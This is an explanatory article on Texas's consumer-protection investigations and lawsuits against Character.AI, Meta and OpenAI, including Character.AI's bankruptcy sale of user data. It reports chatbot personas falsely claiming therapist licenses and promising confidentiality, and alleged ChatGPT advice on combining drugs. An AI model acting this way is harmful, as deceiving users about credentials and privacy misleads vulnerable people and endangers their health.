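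It is less certain that a child would be misled. Texas courts ask whether a statement could deceive an ordinary person, even an ignorant, unthinking or credulous one, which favors the state. But the people who ran these tests were all adults who knew they were talking to software. Some of the Reddit users who praised "Psychologist" highly may have known it too, since a person can find a chatbot comforting without believing it has a degree.

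In a similar Florida case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to a "licensed CBT therapist". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed her deceptive practices claim to proceed because she alleged that her son believed the characters were real. The court counted the personas labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist" among the properly alleged deceptions, but noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed they were licensed.

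Unlike Garcia, Texas would not have to show that the deception had harmed someone, so it could base a case on the therapist personas alone. A child who had believed one would still be a far more persuasive witness than a consumer advocate who had tested one with questions.

### Promises of confidentiality

The privacy allegation is easier to test, because one can compare the personas' replies with the companies' own documents. On Meta, "therapyy" said everything was "Completely confidential" and "HIPAA compliant". HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds health providers and insurers and does not generally cover chatbot platforms. Character.AI's "Therapist" also said it would keep conversations confidential, except where a legal process required disclosure. When Hengesbach and Winters's researcher later asked the five Character.AI personas whether they would share the conversation, all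 five said they would keep it confidential or wouldn't share it without consent, though the psychiatrist made an exception for risks of harm.

According to the Consumer Federation of America, Character.AI's policies in May 2025 allowed it to use conversations to train models, develop products and market its services. The company had told Tidy that chats were private to users but that staff could read them when necessary, such as for safeguarding. Meta's policies allowed it to use information from its platforms for advertising and product development and to share it with third parties. Both sets of terms conflict with a promise that a conversation will stay between the user and the persona.

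Paxton's office went further and alleged that the companies exploit the conversations for targeted advertising, though having the right to do so does not prove that they do. Meta's position in August 2025 was that it did not use information from its Meta AI chatbot for advertising, according to heise's *US Attorney investigates AI chatbots from Meta and Character.ai*. On December 16, 2025, Meta began using chatbot conversations to target advertisements, Hengesbach and Winters report. The advertising allegation against Meta therefore looks considerably stronger for conversations after that date than for those before the announcement.

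The companies could argue that they hid nothing, since anyone can read their terms. This would help more against a charge of withholding information than against a charge of misrepresenting the service, because a chatbot's false reply is still false even if the terms correct it.

This is probably Texas's best claim. Character.AI can argue that a therapist persona's degree is fictional and that its disclaimer tells users so. But the conversation logs are real, so even a user who treats the persona as fiction may reasonably want to know who will read the messages, and the persona gives a false answer.

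### Whether the companies marketed therapy

The allegation that the companies market themselves as mental health tools is the weakest as worded. As Engadget noted, neither company says its platform should be used for that purpose. Both forbid it, at least in their terms. Character.AI's prohibit content that "seeks to provide medical, legal, financial or tax advice", and Meta's prohibit using its AIs to solicit professional advice.

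Texas would do better to point to what the companies' systems promote. The federation found that searching these services for "licensed therapist" turned up many supposed professionals. After its testers stopped using Character.AI, the company emailed them about ten therapist personas, and more messages arrived up to 18 days later. The emails omitted the warning about licenses. When Tidy asked about the therapy personas in 2024, a Character.AI spokeswoman said the company was "happy to see people are finding great support and connection", though she advised users to consult certified professionals.

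None of this amounts to an advertisement for therapy, and Character.AI could say that its software sends similar emails about pirates and anime heroes. But because the company bans medical personas and then invites people back to them, it would have difficulty arguing that users created them without its knowledge. The federation also pointed out that Character.AI had blocked some other characters, including Superman and Adolf Hitler, and that ChatGPT did not claim a license or confidentiality when asked. It was evidently possible to prevent chatbots from making these claims.

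### Free speech and the *Garcia* ruling

Character.AI's other likely defense is the First Amendment. In Garcia's case, its lawyers compared the suit to failed attempts to blame suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," Character.AI lawyer Jonathan Blavin wrote in a filing that Courthouse News quoted.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit on this ground. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said it first had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had relied on analogies with video game characters and social media without explaining how they applied. Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a decision to a language model. Conway wrote that she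 was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

This left the question open, so the ruling did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, emphasizes the words "at this stage". FIRE, a free speech group, calls the analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court had reached a final answer. A Texas court would not have to follow Conway's ruling.

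Texas could concede that the replies are speech and still argue that they misdescribe a product, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. The company would say that the replies are dialogue in an interactive story. A chatbot's claim to have trained at a famous university could be either a product description or dialogue, but a promise about who sees the user's messages is much harder to defend as dialogue.

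### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Texas had used the DTPA against a medical AI company before. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm, sold hospitals software that drafts clinical notes and summarizes patients' conditions. Four major Texas hospitals gave it patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of seriously false output, of less than 1 per 100,000. The state alleged that the figures were deceptive, and the two sides announced a settlement in September 2024, described in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*.

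For five years, Pieces must explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or potential harmful uses of its products. The agreement, an assurance of voluntary compliance, is cautiously worded. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes it as calling the figures "likely inaccurate" and saying that they "may have violated the DTPA". Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

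The Pieces settlement is a more useful precedent for remedies than for liability. Texas could ask Character.AI and Meta for similar disclosures about what their personas can't do and who can read the chats. But Pieces published its accuracy figures on its own website, as Troutman (2024) notes, so they were clearly the company's claims. A chatbot's license number appears in a private conversation, under a name that a student in New Zealand may have chosen, so Texas would have to persuade a court that the company is responsible for it.

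## What followed up to December 2026: product changes, lawsuits and a bankruptcy

Texas has not yet asked a court to hold Character.AI or Meta responsible for what a chatbot persona tells people. By early December 2026, no Texas lawsuit, settlement or closing notice concerning Character.AI or Meta AI Studio had become public. The investigations may have ended quietly, because the attorney general can drop an investigation without announcing it. A settlement would be harder to miss, since it would need a court's approval and Paxton's office tends to publicize its results.

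### New limits for teenagers

Character.AI and Meta both restricted teenagers' access anyway. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 on November 25, 2025, after limiting them to two hours a day. These users could still use the characters in other features, such as those for making stories and videos. The company also began to estimate users' ages instead of relying only on the birth dates they entered. It attributed the chat ban to news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked.

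Character.AI did not say which regulators it meant. By then Texas had sent its demands, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered both companies in September to explain how they protected children, and several families were suing. Texas was probably one of several sources of pressure, and no public evidence singles it out.

In August 2025, after Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules, the company said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and would limit which personas teenagers could use. In October it promised controls that would let parents turn off teenagers' private chats with personas. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to personas while it built a new version, though they could keep using its general AI assistant. Meta said it was responding to parents who wanted more insight and control. The timing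 suggests another motive, since New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta was about to go to trial.

None of this resolves the therapy investigation. Adults could still talk to therapist personas on Character.AI, and Texas can still sue over what either company did before it changed its policies.

### The families settle and Kentucky sues

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, but did not disclose the terms. The agreements covered Megan Garcia's case and the two Texas families' case. A private settlement does not bind the state, and Texas could still seek evidence from the families.

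That same month, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, under consumer protection and data privacy laws broadly similar to the DTPA and the TDPSA. It made its allegations in a public complaint that the company had to answer in court, while Texas had published only press releases after 13 months of investigating.

Paxton could also have taken Kentucky's approach and claimed under the DTPA that Character.AI marketed a dangerous product as safe. That claim does not depend on whether the SCOPE Act covers chatbots or whether anyone believed a persona's credentials. He may have wanted more evidence first, or may have had higher priorities.

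### Texas's suits against Snap, WhatsApp and Discord

Paxton was willing to sue technology companies, and in February 2026 he sued Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, in Collin County, north of Dallas. Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety* reports that the suit followed an investigation by his office and made claims under the DTPA and the SCOPE Act. Texas alleged that Snap had deceived consumers about the harm that disappearing messages, endless scrolling and autoplay can do to young users. Snap may have been among the eleven unnamed companies in the December 2024 investigation.

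Discord was under investigation, and Texas sued it on May 22, 2026, accusing it of exposing children to predators and deceiving users about the platform's safety. The suit came four days before Paxton faced Senator John Cornyn in the Republican runoff (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The timing invites suspicion of a political motive, though Nevada, Indiana and New Jersey had recently sued Discord too.

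In the same month, Texas sued Netflix, sued Meta and WhatsApp, and began investigating Meta's AI-powered smart glasses, according to Crowell & Moring. The WhatsApp suit is the most relevant to personas because Texas accused Meta of misleading people about the privacy of their messages, and a persona that promises confidentiality raises a similar issue. But WhatsApp's privacy promises appear in Meta's own marketing, so Texas does not have to argue about whether a chatbot's words count as the company's.

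These cases rest on a very broad reading of the DTPA. Citing the state's suit against the game platform Roblox, Bracewell and Syed (2026) warn in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that this reading can turn even old, obscure or subjective statements into violations. If courts accept it, Texas could build a case against Character.AI from the company's statements about safety, without relying on the personas' replies.

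### The suit against OpenAI

On October 23, 2026, Texas sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. This was the state's first lawsuit over a general-purpose chatbot, and OpenAI was not one of the two companies Texas had been investigating over therapy personas. The petition has one count under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026).

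Under the DTPA, Texas alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers, offered children unsuitable content without adequate age checks and promoted an unreliable product as reliable. It also alleges that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to win users' trust.

Like the August 2025 investigation, that last allegation treats what a chatbot says about itself as a false statement by the company. The allegation is easier to make against OpenAI than against Character.AI, because an ordinary ChatGPT conversation has no persona written by another user, so OpenAI has little basis for claiming that someone else supplied the words. If Texas wins on this point, it could use the ruling against Meta and Character.AI, at least for replies that go beyond what a persona's creator wrote.

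Texas cites several deaths as examples of the danger. It alleges that Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. It also describes ChatGPT conversations that preceded shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Other plaintiffs had already sued over these events. No court has ruled on Texas's claims. Because the DTPA mostly excludes claims for injury and death, the incidents are more useful to Texas as evidence that OpenAI's safety statements were false.

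The SCOPE Act count has more obvious problems. Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, and that the paid version asks for an age but does not verify it. Since the Act does not require ordinary services to verify a user's age, only the free version, as alleged, clearly breaches it. Texas also alleges that OpenAI does not verify that supposed parents are parents, and does not give verified parents the tools the Act requires. OpenAI offers parental controls, but the Act separately requires it to verify parents.

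All of this assumes that ChatGPT meets the Act's social-interaction test, though most people use it alone. Texas could cite group chats and the custom chatbots that users publish, but its argument looks weaker than it does against Character.AI, where sharing characters is central to the service. The suit may at least produce the first ruling on whether the SCOPE Act applies to AI chatbots.

Texas wants civil penalties under the DTPA, the surrender of OpenAI's gains and a jury trial. It also wants the court to:

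- bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas;
- stop ChatGPT from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence;
- forbid the release of any new model to Texans until an independent evaluator, approved by the court, has reviewed its safeguards and approved its release.

The first and third requests go well beyond correcting false statements. The SCOPE Act sets conditions for serving minors but does not ban minors from ordinary services, and the evaluator would also control what adults could use. A court could find OpenAI liable and still refuse both requests. OpenAI would probably argue that requiring advance approval for a model violates the First Amendment.

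OpenAI did not address the individual allegations when it replied to Smalley for *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). A spokesperson said the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce its risks, and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Smalley called the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual, though Florida had already named him as a defendant in its own *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued the company nine days before Texas did.

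### Why Texas did not use its new AI law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), a law written specifically for AI, took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Hudson Cook had noted that the law was coming when Paxton opened the therapy investigation. But Bot Mutiny's account of the OpenAI petition lists no claim under it.

TRAIGA forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, self-harm, violence or crime. Texas probably left the law out because it requires intent. A state might prove that OpenAI and Character.AI, which both profit from keeping people talking, ignored the risks. Proving that they aimed to make users hurt themselves is much harder, and the DTPA generally does not require it.

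The procedure also favors using the older law, the DTPA. TRAIGA gives a company 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies it, while the DTPA has no grace period. Nelson's death and the Florida shooting both happened before TRAIGA took effect.

TRAIGA's penalties are higher, at $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot fix. The law might suit a case in which internal documents showed that a company had deliberately designed a chatbot to encourage self-harm. It does not help much with therapist personas, because its general duty to tell people they are dealing with AI applies to government agencies and health care, not to every consumer chatbot.

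### Elon Musk, Grok and the next attorney general

OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's Senate campaign. Musk's chatbot, Grok, had been criticized for letting users make fake pornographic images from real photos, including photos of children. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that California's attorney general opened an investigation into Grok, but Texas took no action against Musk. Paxton's office does not appear to have publicly answered criticism of how it treated Musk.

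Texas's suit against OpenAI can be explained without Musk's funding, because nine other states had already sued the company and Musk was not funding all of their attorneys general. The lack of any action over Grok is harder to explain, because sexual images of children are at least as serious as the conduct Paxton was pursuing elsewhere. He may have been investigating Grok without disclosing it, but he readily announced his investigations of other companies. OpenAI could complain of selective enforcement, though courts rarely dismiss a case for that reason.

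Paxton lost his Senate race and will leave office in January 2027, when Nathan Johnson becomes attorney general. The suits against OpenAI, Snap, Discord and Meta will continue unless Johnson settles or withdraws them, because the plaintiff is the State of Texas. Johnson will also have to decide whether to keep the private lawyers Paxton hired for the OpenAI case, including Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton in his 2023 impeachment.

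Johnson could drop the demand for a court-approved evaluator and keep the claims about children, which have support in both parties. He will also inherit whatever documents Meta and Character.AI have handed over. By then, Character.AI may have sold its whole business.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and proposed to sell or license substantially all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was facing private lawsuits and investigations by American states and foreign regulators. It is unclear how much these contributed to its bankruptcy.

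The assets included the conversations. Within three days, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*). The group, from 39 states and the District of Columbia, set nine conditions. The company's 48-page form contract for bidders contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*), but a judge can still add conditions to the order that approves a sale.

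The opening bidder for the app made the states more suspicious. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was incorporated on November 13, and the next day Character.AI chose its $10 million offer to start the auction. Character.AI tried to keep the backer's identity secret, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale, claiming that the data for sale included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The judge allowed the bid on the condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

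Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction and would get Character.AI's brand, app and AI models. Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million, including cash and other consideration, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a permanent but non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expected to complete them around December 31.

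Character.AI denied that the deal was a sale of data to a data buyer. It said that users' information would move with the app so that they could keep their characters and chat histories, and that no accounts or data belonging to users under 18 would go to Smirks and Pangs.

This concession is substantial but leaves gaps. The company can exclude only the children it has identified, so the account of a nine-year-old who registered as an adult and was missed by the age checks would presumably go to the new owner. Excluding an account from the sale also does not delete it, so the court would need to decide what happens to the remaining records. The buyer would also get the AI models, which the Texas families alleged the company had trained on children's conversations.

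Bankruptcy law provides another check if a company's privacy policy forbids sharing personal information with outsiders. An independent consumer privacy ombudsman can advise the judge on what customers would lose in a sale and how to limit the harm, and the judge must consider whether the sale would break other laws. But many privacy policies permit transfers when a business is sold, and the law does not require an ombudsman in those cases.

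Texas had a good argument for objecting, because the SCOPE Act bars covered services from selling a known minor's information unless a verified parent allows it. Yet a published list of 41 objecting states does not include Texas. Paxton may have filed something separately, but his absence from such a broad coalition is odd because his office had been investigating the company for almost two years.

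### What Texas can still do to a bankrupt company

A Chapter 11 filing automatically halts most lawsuits and debt collection against a company, but not a state's use of its regulatory powers. Texas could therefore still enforce its CID or sue Character.AI under the DTPA, though it could not collect a penalty in the usual way.

| Step | During the bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Demand documents or testimony | Generally allowed |
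| Sue for an order to stop deceptive conduct | Generally allowed |
| Have a court set the amount of a penalty | Generally allowed |
| Collect the penalty | Only through the bankruptcy case |
| Make the app's buyer pay for Character.AI's past conduct | Usually barred if the sale order says so |

Texas might therefore collect very little of a large penalty. A $60 million penalty, for example, would exceed the two winning bids combined, and Texas would have to share with other creditors whatever remained after the company paid secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. If the case became a Chapter 7 liquidation, penalties that do not compensate anyone for a loss would rank behind ordinary unsecured debts.

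Once Character.AI sells the app, it will have no chatbot to correct under an injunction, and the order might not bind the buyer, Smirks and Pangs. But Smirks and Pangs would have to obey Texas law from the day it took over. If the app's therapist personas still displayed made-up licenses, Texas could investigate and sue the new owner for its own conduct, without having to seek payment from the bankrupt company.

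The attorney general may need to act quickly to preserve evidence, because the records could soon be split between a buyer and a company with few staff left. He has more time to claim money, because government agencies generally get at least 180 days from a bankruptcy filing to submit claims, which here runs to about April 10, 2027. Johnson will be in office by then, so he can file a claim for Texas if Paxton does not.
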